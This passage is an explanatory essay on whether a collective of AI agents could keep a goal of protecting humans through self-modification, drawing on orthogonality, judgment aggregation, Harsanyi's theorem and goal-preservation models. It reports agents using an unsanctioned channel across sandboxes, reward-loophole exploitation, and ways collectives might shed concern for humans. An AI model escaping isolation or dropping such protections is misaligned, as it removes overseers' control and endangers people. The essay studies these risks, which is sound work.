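# Could a collective superintelligence keep a goal of protecting humans and other weaker agents?

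## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. A large group of AI agents could qualify if their joint ability were superhuman, even if none of them was remarkable alone. Such a group is a collective, and each agent in it is a member. The question is whether a collective could keep a goal of protecting humans and other agents weaker than itself, even as it rewrites its own programs.

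Suppose a company runs ten thousand AI agents whose main task is to design their replacements. The company gave the first generation a rule to look after humans and not sacrifice them to other projects. Each new generation has a new architecture, new training data and a new division of labour. By the fiftieth generation, none of the original agents is still running, and no human has read most of the code. The rule still governs the agents only if every generation passed it on in a form the next could understand, the word "human" has kept referring to the right beings, and the agents follow the rule even when it hinders their other projects.

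"Weaker agents" here means humans, animals, and AI systems too weak to defend their interests against the collective, all of which might need such protection. Michael Bukatin, writing as mishka, posed the question in 2023 for a self-improving ecosystem of superintelligent AI systems, in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*. He saw no reason why goals that outsiders impose would survive the ecosystem's upheavals, and he listed the stability and invariance of important goals among the technical problems to study.

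### Forms of superintelligence and kinds of collective

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in a 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it is best at work that divides into parts that members can do in parallel. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

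Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A large group of ordinary researchers, given time, might design a mind of higher quality than any of theirs. This makes a protective goal harder to keep, because a collective that succeeds at its research might build one very capable mind and hand control to it. The goal would have to survive that handover as well as smaller changes.

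Collectives also differ among themselves, in how alike the members are and in whether anyone planned the group.

- **Copies of one program.** The members start with the same goals because they start as the same software. *Superintelligence 5* lists this among the advantages of digital minds: duplication can give a group well-aligned goals. Duplication spreads faults equally well, so a flaw in how one copy understands "look after humans" is a flaw in all of them.
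- **A coalition of unlike agents.** Different developers built the members, the members want different things, and they act together under some agreement, such as a contract or a voting rule. A protective goal can then be one of the terms of the agreement even if some members would not have chosen it.
- **An ecosystem with no common plan.** Agents trade, compete, copy one another and build successors, and nobody designed the whole. A market economy is a familiar example. An ecosystem may have no goal in the ordinary sense, and to call it protective can only mean that the way its members interact reliably leaves the weak safe.

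Real groups will blur these distinctions. Copies that spend months on different tasks accumulate different memories and are no longer quite the same. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggested that software agents might also swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities, until the population resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. For some purposes, he suggested, it would be better to classify such a system by its final values than by bodies or memories. The number of members in a collective like that is not very informative, and a lasting goal may be the main thing that makes it the same collective from one year to the next.

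### Goals, utility functions and successors

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If a collective keeps people healthy only because they maintain its power stations, its concern for them is instrumental and ends once robots can do the maintenance.

A utility function makes the difference exact. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Let a collective's utility function be

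U = P + w × H

where P measures the success of the collective's own projects, H measures the welfare of weaker agents, and w is the weight that this welfare carries. If w is above zero, the collective counts it as a gain when people are better off, even if its projects gain nothing. If w is zero, the collective will still protect people wherever a rise in H happens to bring a rise in P. An observer might watch both collectives for years and see no difference in behaviour, because the difference appears only when H and P come apart.

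A protective goal is a final goal that gives weight to the welfare of weaker agents, or a binding rule to the same effect. Unlike a weight, a rule excludes certain options however highly they would have scored. The formula is an idealisation, because a group whose members disagree may not behave as if it had a single utility function.

Self-modification is any change that an agent or a collective makes to its own program, goals or rules, including building a successor, which is the version that results. For a collective, it also includes changes to membership and procedure, which can alter what the group does even if no member changes its own goals. Suppose 10,000 agents decide by majority vote, and 6,000 of them hold the protective goal. To speed up their research, they add 3,000 agents that lack it. The 6,000 are now 46 per cent of 13,000, and the group votes the other way. Adding members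 and reorganising them are the ordinary ways to make a collective more capable, and both can change what it pursues.

A lasting protective goal would have to be an invariant, a property that stays true, exactly or approximately, through every self-modification.

### Intelligence and concern for the weak

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent group would work out for itself that it ought to treat the weak well. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. An agent could apply any amount of that skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming a better planner does not in itself change the agent's goal.

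David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom did not want to rely on it. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He gave the same answer to the view that there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, since an agent could be superb at planning and lack the ability to grasp such facts. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around this preference.

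The answer depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, which a critic can dispute. Someone who thinks that real understanding of the world includes understanding right and wrong can accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect the systems people build to have this fuller kind of intelligence. The thesis does not refute that expectation, because it is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. But it does shift the burden of proof to the critic, who has to explain how moral insight would develop along with planning ability, since a collective that is merely excellent at planning is already a danger to anyone in its way.

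Bostrom also allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. He noted that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. So some pairings of goal and intelligence can exist at a given moment but not last once the mind can change itself. The thesis leaves open whether concern for the weak is one of these pairings. It gives no reason to assume that a superintelligent collective will care about humans, or that it cannot. Bostrom warned that giving a superintelligent agent a goal that respects humans might be hard even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

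This is why "could hold" and "would adopt" are separate questions. The first is whether a protective goal would last once somebody had competently installed it in a collective, and the second is whether a collective would adopt such a goal if nobody installed it. Bostrom listed three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited human motives if it began as a copy of a human brain, or it may have instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do things that would help it achieve almost any goal. Design and inheritance matter mostly for the "could" question. Instrumental reasons matter for both, since Bostrom thinks they include a reason for an agent to preserve its existing final goals.

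Evidence about whether a collective would keep a protective goal is a poor guide to whether it would adopt one on its own, and the reverse is also true. A collective might keep the goal through many redesigns even if it would never have adopted it on its own. Another might readily adopt the goal because protecting weaker agents benefits it, and later drop it just as readily.

### What "stable" can mean

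People call a goal stable in at least three senses, and the arguments about self-modifying systems give different results for each.

In the strictest sense, keeping a goal means that every successor has exactly the same goal as its predecessor. This standard is hard to meet over many redesigns. If each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives a thousand redesigns is about 37 per cent (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

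A goal can also be stable because something corrects it after each disturbance, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In a collective, the correction might come from members that have not drifted, or from an archived copy of the original rule that successors must consult. Suppose every redesign adds one unit of error, but the collective first halves whatever error has built up. The total then never exceeds two units, however many redesigns there are. Without the correction, it could reach a thousand units after a thousand redesigns. The error stays bounded only if the correcting mechanism itself survives the redesigns.

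In the weakest, approximate sense, the goal may change as long as it stays within some fixed distance of where it began. Making only small changes does not guarantee this. If the weight w in the formula above loses 1 per cent of its value at each redesign, about 13 per cent remains after 200 redesigns and less than 1 per cent after 500. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before would never see a change larger than 1 per cent.

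Keeping a goal in any of these senses doesn't mean the goal was good to begin with. If a collective perfectly preserves a badly worded rule, it also makes the mistake in the wording permanent.

### The size of agent groups in 2026

Groups as large as the one in the opening example already exist, though none is a superintelligence. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. OpenAI, with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research, set thousands of agents to work in parallel on data from millions of brain cells, as it announced in October in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The preprint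 gives the number of agents as 1,946, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026).

Membership is less clear-cut in two other groups. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the outside investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (computing environments meant to isolate them) used an unsanctioned channel in July. So a collective can form where its operators intended only separate agents. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a research project that was mixed by design. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and the agents exchanged some 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves.

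Adding more agents may not be enough to produce superintelligence. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He admits that the data are thin. The results from the 936 agents fit his view so far. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports that only 20 per cent of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89 per cent of comparable human papers. If Naam is right, a collective would have to become superintelligent mainly by redesigning its members to be better, and redesign is the process that puts a protective goal at risk.

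AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but they do not yet do it alone. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

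An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. Outsiders can verify little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

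### How a collective could lose the goal

The members of a collective superintelligence may never share a protective goal, because the procedure that combines their preferences can leave out a concern that many of them have. If they do share one, a redesign can delete or distort it, by accident or by choice. They may not notice, because it is hard for them to check a successor more complex than they are. The goal's wording can also stay the same while what it refers to changes, so that "human" or "welfare" covers fewer beings, or different ones. The collective may still care about the weak, but so little that almost any other interest outweighs that concern. If members protect the weak out of self-interest, they may stop when doing so no longer benefits them. Members that devote no resources to the weak may also outgrow those that do, until hardly any agents with the goal are left.

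## How many agents come to share one goal

A collective can keep a protective goal only if it can have goals at all, and some groups can't. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. These conditions don't require a brain or a single body. List counts firms, courts and nation states as agents, and he treats them as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social instead of electronic.

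A group agent needs a structure for forming judgments as a group, such as a voting procedure or an agreed way of deliberating, as List explains in *Collective Wisdom*. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street have no such structure, so they are not a group agent. Workers who merely go on strike together are not one either, because each worker is still the one who believes, wants and acts. So a shared message channel, like the one that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used in July 2026, does not by itself make a group agent. The agents would also need a regular way of turning many opinions into one position that guides what they all do.

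List thinks group agents are real mainly because social scientists cannot explain some groups without them. Economists treat a firm as an agent that seeks profit, and this can explain what the firm does even when its managers disagree about strategy. By the same test, a collective has a protective goal if assuming that it cares about weaker agents explains its behaviour, especially when protecting them means giving up something else it wants.

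Philosophers still disagree about whether a group is an agent in its own right or only a set of individuals with synchronised intentions. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Philip Pettit's account with Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals came to synchronise their intentions. If a collective is only its synchronised members, its protective goal lasts only as long as enough of them share it. If it is an agent in its own right, the goal can outlive the members who introduced it, much as a company's policy can outlive its founders.

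A group agent can also do harm that none of its members intended. List gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Philosophers have begun to ask similar questions about groups that include AI systems. In July 2025, the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

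### The discursive dilemma

A group can contradict itself even when no member does. Suppose three members each judge three claims: a plan harms humans, the collective must not harm humans, and the plan is forbidden. They all agree that the third claim is true if and only if the first two are.

| | The plan harms humans | We must not harm humans | The plan is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
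| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Member B thinks a large enough benefit can justify harming people. Member C accepts the rule but believes the plan is harmless. Each member's answers are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

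List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. They looked for one with three properties:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it gives no member's opinions special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view of each claim depends only on the members' views of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

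No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group has a view on every claim, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. A collective has to give up at least one of these conditions or guarantees, and which one it gives up can determine whether humans are safe.

The group might treat some claims as premises, vote only on those, and derive the rest. In the table, this procedure forbids the plan. If the group votes only on the conclusion, the plan goes ahead by two votes to one, even though the members and their opinions are the same.

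Voting on premises is sometimes less safe than voting on the plan itself. Suppose a plan may proceed if the harm is small, the benefit is large, and the group can undo it later. Each of three members doubts a different condition. All three would stop the plan, but each condition passes two to one, so a vote on the premises approves it. List and Pettit describe a case with the same structure, in which three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They found no independent way to tell which claims a group should treat as premises. Whoever chooses the questions a collective votes on therefore has some control over how it treats weaker agents.

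A group can also let one member or a small panel settle any contradiction in its judgments. The group's judgments are then as consistent as that member's or panel's, but humans' safety may depend on who is chosen.

A group can also avoid contradiction by requiring a supermajority and leaving some questions open. With k claims to settle, it endorses only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept. For the three claims in the table, that means more than two-thirds, so the group endorses none of the majority's answers. With 100 claims, it means more than 99 per cent. The plan then goes ahead only if the collective's default is to act unless it has endorsed a prohibition, rather than to wait until it has endorsed a permission.

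The remaining option is for the members to agree more. If all three accepted the rule against harming humans, each would judge the plan forbidden exactly when they judged it harmful, so the majority votes on those two questions would always match. A protective rule that every member accepts is therefore much safer than one that two-thirds accept, though both would win a vote.

These contradictions can build up over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and then has to decide in September whether to cut everything else. Similarly, a collective might adopt a rule against harming humans in January, conclude in June that a certain kind of factory harms them, and approve one in September, with a majority voting honestly each time. A group that can also vote to change its own rules has another way to reach that result.

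### Harsanyi's theorem

Judgments are either yes or no, but members also want things more or less strongly. The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem covers goals of this kind. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version for an agent that acts on behalf of several parties. It has three conditions. Each party has a utility function and judges uncertain prospects by their expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The parties agree on those probabilities. And the agent's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. The policy then maximises the expected value of

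U_group = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the parties' utility functions and the weights a₁ to aₙ are fixed numbers, none below zero, that add up to 1.

The proof is geometric. With two parties, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives them. The agent can also choose between policies by a weighted coin toss, so the possible outcomes form a convex shape, one with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its outer edge. At every point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights on the two parties' utilities.

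Humans and other weaker agents can affect the result only if their own utility functions are in the sum or some members' utility functions already include concern for them. Otherwise, the collective can satisfy every condition of the theorem while ruining them, because Pareto optimality is defined only over the parties to the agreement.

Suppose every member values the collective's own projects, P, and gives some weight to the welfare of weaker agents, H, so that member i's utility is P + wᵢ × H. The group's weight on H is then the average of the members' weights, taken in the proportions a₁ to aₙ. If three members have equal say, and one has a w of 0.6 while the others have a w of zero, the group's w is 0.2. The caring member would reject a plan that adds 10 to P and takes 30 from H (10 − 18 = −8), but the group would approve it (10 − 6 = 4). A large majority of indifferent members can dilute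 concern for the weak in this way until it no longer changes any decision.

If the humans join as a fourth party with the utility function H and an equal say, the sum becomes 0.75P + 0.4H, and the group rejects the plan (7.5 − 12 = −4.5). Joining also lets the humans bring their own preferences to the agreement, whereas a member that cares about them promotes its own idea of their welfare, which may be mistaken.

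Equal weights give the parties an equal say only if their utility functions are on a common scale. Utility functions have no natural unit, so doubling all of a party's numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight. In practice, the choice of scale would be part of the bargaining.

### When members disagree about the facts

Fixed weights work only if everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch and Russell give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no fixed weights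 can produce it. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets none of it if her weight is below one-third, half if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and all of it if her weight is above two-thirds.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had worked out what replaces the fixed weights. In an efficient agreement, each party's influence changes as the evidence comes in:

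new weight of party i is proportional to aᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability, under party i's original beliefs, of what the agent has since observed. The agreement works like an ongoing bet in which influence shifts to the parties whose predictions come true.

Suppose a collective has two members that start with equal influence. One gives human welfare a weight (w) of 0.6, and the other gives it 0. Three events then occur. The first member had given each a probability of 0.2, and the second had given each 0.8. Multiplying each member's influence by the probabilities it gave makes the ratio between them 1 to 4 after the first event, 1 to 16 after the second, and 1 to 64 after the third. The first member's share of influence falls from a half to about 1.5 per cent, and the group's weight on human welfare falls from 0.3 to about 0.009, even though neither member has changed its mind about humans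 and nobody has redesigned the group.

The caring member signed willingly. It estimated the chance of all three events occurring at less than 1 per cent (0.2³ again), and if none had occurred, the ratio would have been 64 to 1 in its favour. The events may also have had nothing to do with humans, just as the colour of the cake had nothing to do with appetite. Under such an agreement, concern for the weak gains or loses influence depending on how well the members who hold it forecast events, whatever the subject.

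There is no general reason why caring members should forecast worse than others, but humans would almost certainly forecast worse than a superintelligence, which undermines the idea of protecting them by making them parties. Suppose humans give a probability of 50 per cent to each of a long series of yes-or-no events, while the AI members correctly favour one outcome at 60 per cent. After 100 events, 60 of which go the way the AI members favoured, the humans' weight relative to the AI members' has shrunk by a factor of about 7.5. After 1,000 events in the same proportion, it has shrunk by a factor of more than 500 million.

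Humans could prevent this by adopting the AI members' forecasts before signing, because the weights stay fixed when all parties share the same beliefs. But they would have to trust the forecasts of the agents they are bargaining with. Critch and Russell suggest research on how the parties could share information before signing, perhaps in exchange for adjusted weights.

The agreement could also set a minimum weight for human welfare that no bet could lower. This would be less efficient for the members, because it may rule out bets that all of them expect to gain from. They would therefore have a continuing reason to remove the minimum.

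Real collectives may not make agreements of this kind. Critch and Russell prove their theorem for policies that the parties fix at the start, and leave for later work the case in which the parties stay active afterwards, as members of a collective do. They also note that the parties who lose the bets must remain willing to uphold the contract. A collective whose members often break such contracts will lose influence less predictably, but a protective goal that depends on a contract will be no safer there.

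### Whether a large mind needs a single utility function

So far the collective has behaved like one agent with one utility function, even if its weights change. Some writers think a large mind need not work this way. That would matter because a collective that maximises a weighted sum will harm humans if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

The researcher John Wentworth once argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function of its own. On this view, the market resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. Such a committee has incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it prefers neither and stays with whichever it already has.

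A veto would suit a protective goal very well, because a single member that cared about humans could block any change that made them worse off, no matter how many others stood to gain or how much. But vetoes protect the status quo, so an indifferent member could also block improvements for humans who were already badly off.

Wentworth withdrew the argument four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a co-author. Their example is about two friends and pizza toppings, but it also works for a Carer and a Builder who run a collective and choose among three construction plans. Both prefer the Balanced plan to the Slow one. The Builder likes the Fast plan best, while the Carer likes it least because it harms some humans. If each can veto a change, the Carer blocks a switch from the Slow plan to the Fast one, and the Builder blocks a switch from the Fast plan to the Balanced one.

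The two can do better with a contract. The Carer gives up the veto on moves from Slow to Fast with some probability, and the Builder gives up the veto on moves from Fast to Balanced with another. They choose the probabilities so that the Fast plan comes about as often as before. The Slow plan then becomes rarer and the Balanced plan more common, which both prefer. Further contracts can bring further gains as long as gaps of this kind remain in the group's preferences. The process ends when the committee has become a single utility maximiser.

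The Carer is better off by its own standard, and the harmful plan is no more frequent, but humans who were safe under the Slow plan have lost their guarantee. The Carer had good reason to trade away its veto, so its protective goal is now only a weight in the decision. The goal remains a veto only if its holder values the guarantee for its own sake and will not trade it for better average results.

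The paper describes its argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. The argument assumes that the members expect the same future offers. If two members expect different ones, there may be no probabilities that both would accept, although the paper suggests that bets or insurance might fix this. The argument also requires contracts that the members can write and enforce, so vetoes might last a long time in a large and disorderly collective. A superintelligent collective would probably be good at contracts, so vetoes are a doubtful long-term protection.

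Richard Ngo is more optimistic about minds made of many agents. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, while the whole agent also has the goal of making its goals more systematic. Such an agent need not end up with one simple goal. How it develops depends heavily on where it starts, and even "dumb" subagents may keep influence they secured early after others become far more intelligent. He compares this to how his childhood goals still influence him, and to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power.

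If Ngo is right, it is best to install a protective goal early, while its supporters still have bargaining power. He adds that honouring old commitments becomes easier as an agent grows more capable. He can easily fulfil the wishes of his younger self, and he hopes that AI systems will do the same for humans, though he warns against wishful thinking.

Ngo also raises the main difficulty, which is that nothing outside the agent enforces the bargain. A later version may find an old commitment burdensome and realize that the earlier version made it out of ignorance. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so many agents might settle on keeping them. This answer works best for an agent's own past selves. Humans are not earlier versions of an AI collective, so they benefit only if the collective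 counts its promises to them among the commitments it must keep to trust itself.

A comment on Ngo's post compares coalitional agents to the Persian and Roman empires, which often respected the customs of the peoples they absorbed, at least those who surrendered. The commenter expects this tendency to grow stronger with intelligence, but concedes that a coalitional superintelligence might respect human values no more than humans respect ants' values. A coalition could tolerate differences among its members and still exclude humans.

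Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that an intelligence needs many values to work at all. An agent that evaluated every possible course of action against a single utility function could never finish. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Living things cope because evolution gave them many partial values, such as fear, hunger and disgust, which let them notice immediately what is relevant. These values often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this keeps an organism adaptable, because competing concerns limit any extreme solution. He expects that a superintelligence would also need plural values, and so would not remove them as an imperfection.

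On this account, concern for humans could survive as one of the values that restrain the rest, and no single project would be likely to override everything else. There are two problems with relying on this. The first is that a utility function describes what an agent prefers, not how it searches. An agent could search using rough shortcuts and still have one final goal, so the fact that exhaustive search is impossible does not prove that intelligent agents must have many.

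The second is that when values alternate in priority, one may be overridden when it is most needed. Heylighen's example is a person who wants to lose weight but eats without restraint when hungry. A collective might look after humans in ordinary times but stop when it was short of energy or under threat. This is less reliable than giving human protection a modest fixed weight, which would at least apply in every situation.

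Heylighen also gives a reason to expect concern for humans among the plural values. Language models learn from human writing, and in his view they absorb human values along with human knowledge, which makes harmful answers improbable. This may be true of models trained only to predict text, but the argument is weaker for agents that developers also train by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Heylighen himself describes how such systems exploit loopholes in what they are rewarded for.

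No mathematical theory yet settles the dispute, and *Hierarchical Agency* describes the lack of one as a critical gap in AI safety. Such a theory would treat a group and its members as the same type of object, so that we could study how the goals of each affect the other. Harsanyi's theorem and Critch's result are narrower because they describe one agent that serves several parties, not an agent made up of them. For now, Wentworth's later argument is the more cautious basis for planning. In it, collectives can start out with more than one goal, and it gives a specific reason why an arrangement that protects the weak might change.

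### Copies, coalitions and ecosystems

Copies of one program can share a goal most easily. Identical utility functions add up to the same function whatever the weights, so Harsanyi's sum gives the group the goal that each copy has. The copies also start with the same beliefs, and if they share all their observations, they have no disagreements to bet on. As their experiences diverge, they may disagree about whether a given plan is harmful, but as long as they all accept the rule against harm, the contradiction in the table cannot arise. It can return if they split "harmful" into several questions and vote on each separately. The greater danger is that agreement hides an error, because a vote among 10,000 copies that misunderstand human welfare in the same way is no better informed than the opinion of one.

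A coalition of different kinds of agents faces nearly all of these problems at once, but its founders can write terms into the agreement that guard against some of them. They can make humans parties to the agreement and require unanimity for certain decisions, or have the members pool their forecasts before they set the weights. Each of these terms limits what some members could gain, so the coalition needs a way to enforce them.

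An unplanned ecosystem would usually fail List's conditions because it has no procedure for forming judgments as a group. It also has no agreement that could contain a protective rule. Influence still shifts much as it does in Critch's result, though nobody has agreed to it, because traders who predict well grow richer and can pay for more of what they want. How well humans fared would depend on how much wealth and power stayed with them or with members that cared about them. Some members could form a coalition with a protective goal, but the goal would bind only those who joined.

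## Keeping a goal through self-modification

A collective that has agreed on a protective goal will keep rewriting itself, and it could lose the goal in any rewrite. The best-known reason to expect the goal to survive is AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom later refined the argument and called this aim goal-content integrity.

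### Why an agent would guard its goal

An agent that can rewrite itself treats a change of goal like any other action. It predicts what will happen with and without the change, then compares the two futures by its present goal, which is the only standard it has. If its goal changed, its later self would work towards something else, and the present goal would probably be achieved less fully. The agent therefore rejects the change. It also has a reason to prevent accidents or outsiders from changing its goal.

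Suppose a collective has the utility function U = P + 0.6 × H, where P is the success of its own projects and H is the welfare of weaker agents. It expects a P of 100 and an H of 50, for a total utility of 130. Someone proposes a successor that cares only about P. This successor would raise P to 110 but let H fall to zero, which the collective values at only 110, so it rejects the proposal. But if the successor already existed, it would refuse to change back, because doing so would lower P from 110 to 100. The same reasoning applies to any goal, so a collective that is indifferent to humans has just as much reason to stay indifferent.

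*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it now values. Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, since the benefits of a better algorithm and the harm from a subtly altered goal would both last forever. He also expected them to write their goals out explicitly, because designers may bury a goal in a complicated program, where a later version could damage it without noticing.

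The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, so the argument gives a collective that protects humans merely as a means to something else no reason to keep protecting them. He thinks that for software agents, keeping a final goal may matter more than survival. A member that can copy itself loses little by being deleted if its copies keep its goals. Whole generations of members might accept replacement if their successors kept the same goals.

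The argument also doesn't protect each part of a goal separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve the whole set, so we need to know what the goals are and how much each weighs. The same is true of goal preservation. If the collective above had given H a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, keeping its goal would be worth 105 and the successor would still be worth 110. Judging by its present goal, the collective would approve the successor and so remove its own concern for humans. In this example, the concern survives only if its weight is above 0.2.

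### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument altogether in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as she should. On the second she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never neglects a goal while she has it.

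A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants a blue wall, and keeping that wish is a necessary means to getting one. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue. It fails if she wants only to satisfy whatever wishes she has at each moment, because she can still do that after losing the wish for a blue wall.

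Another commenter used formulas to distinguish an agent that adds up the value of all future moments by its current standard from one that scores each moment by the standard it will have then. Only the first kind of agent has a general reason to keep its goal. A co-author of the paper agreed that AI systems might well be of that kind, but replied that Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to hold for any superintelligence, however alien. Whether a collective would guard its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates the future as well as how intelligent it is.

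### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which ways of evaluating the future are safe. In their model, an agent acts, the world responds, and each action can also replace the agent's utility function or its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The value Q of an action then depends on the type of agent:

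- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here E means the expected value, u is the agent's present utility function, and u′ is the one it will have after the action. Its present policy is π, and its policy after the action is π′. V is the value of everything that comes later under the policy in brackets, calculated by the same rule. So a hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goals it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. A realistic agent uses its present goal and predicts how its changed self will act.

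Suppose a collective scores each year by human welfare, which is now 0.8. It considers this year and the next, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It could rewrite its goal so that every outcome scores a perfect 1. It would then neglect humans, and their welfare would fall to 0.1 next year.

| | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Rewrite |
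| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.89 | Keep |

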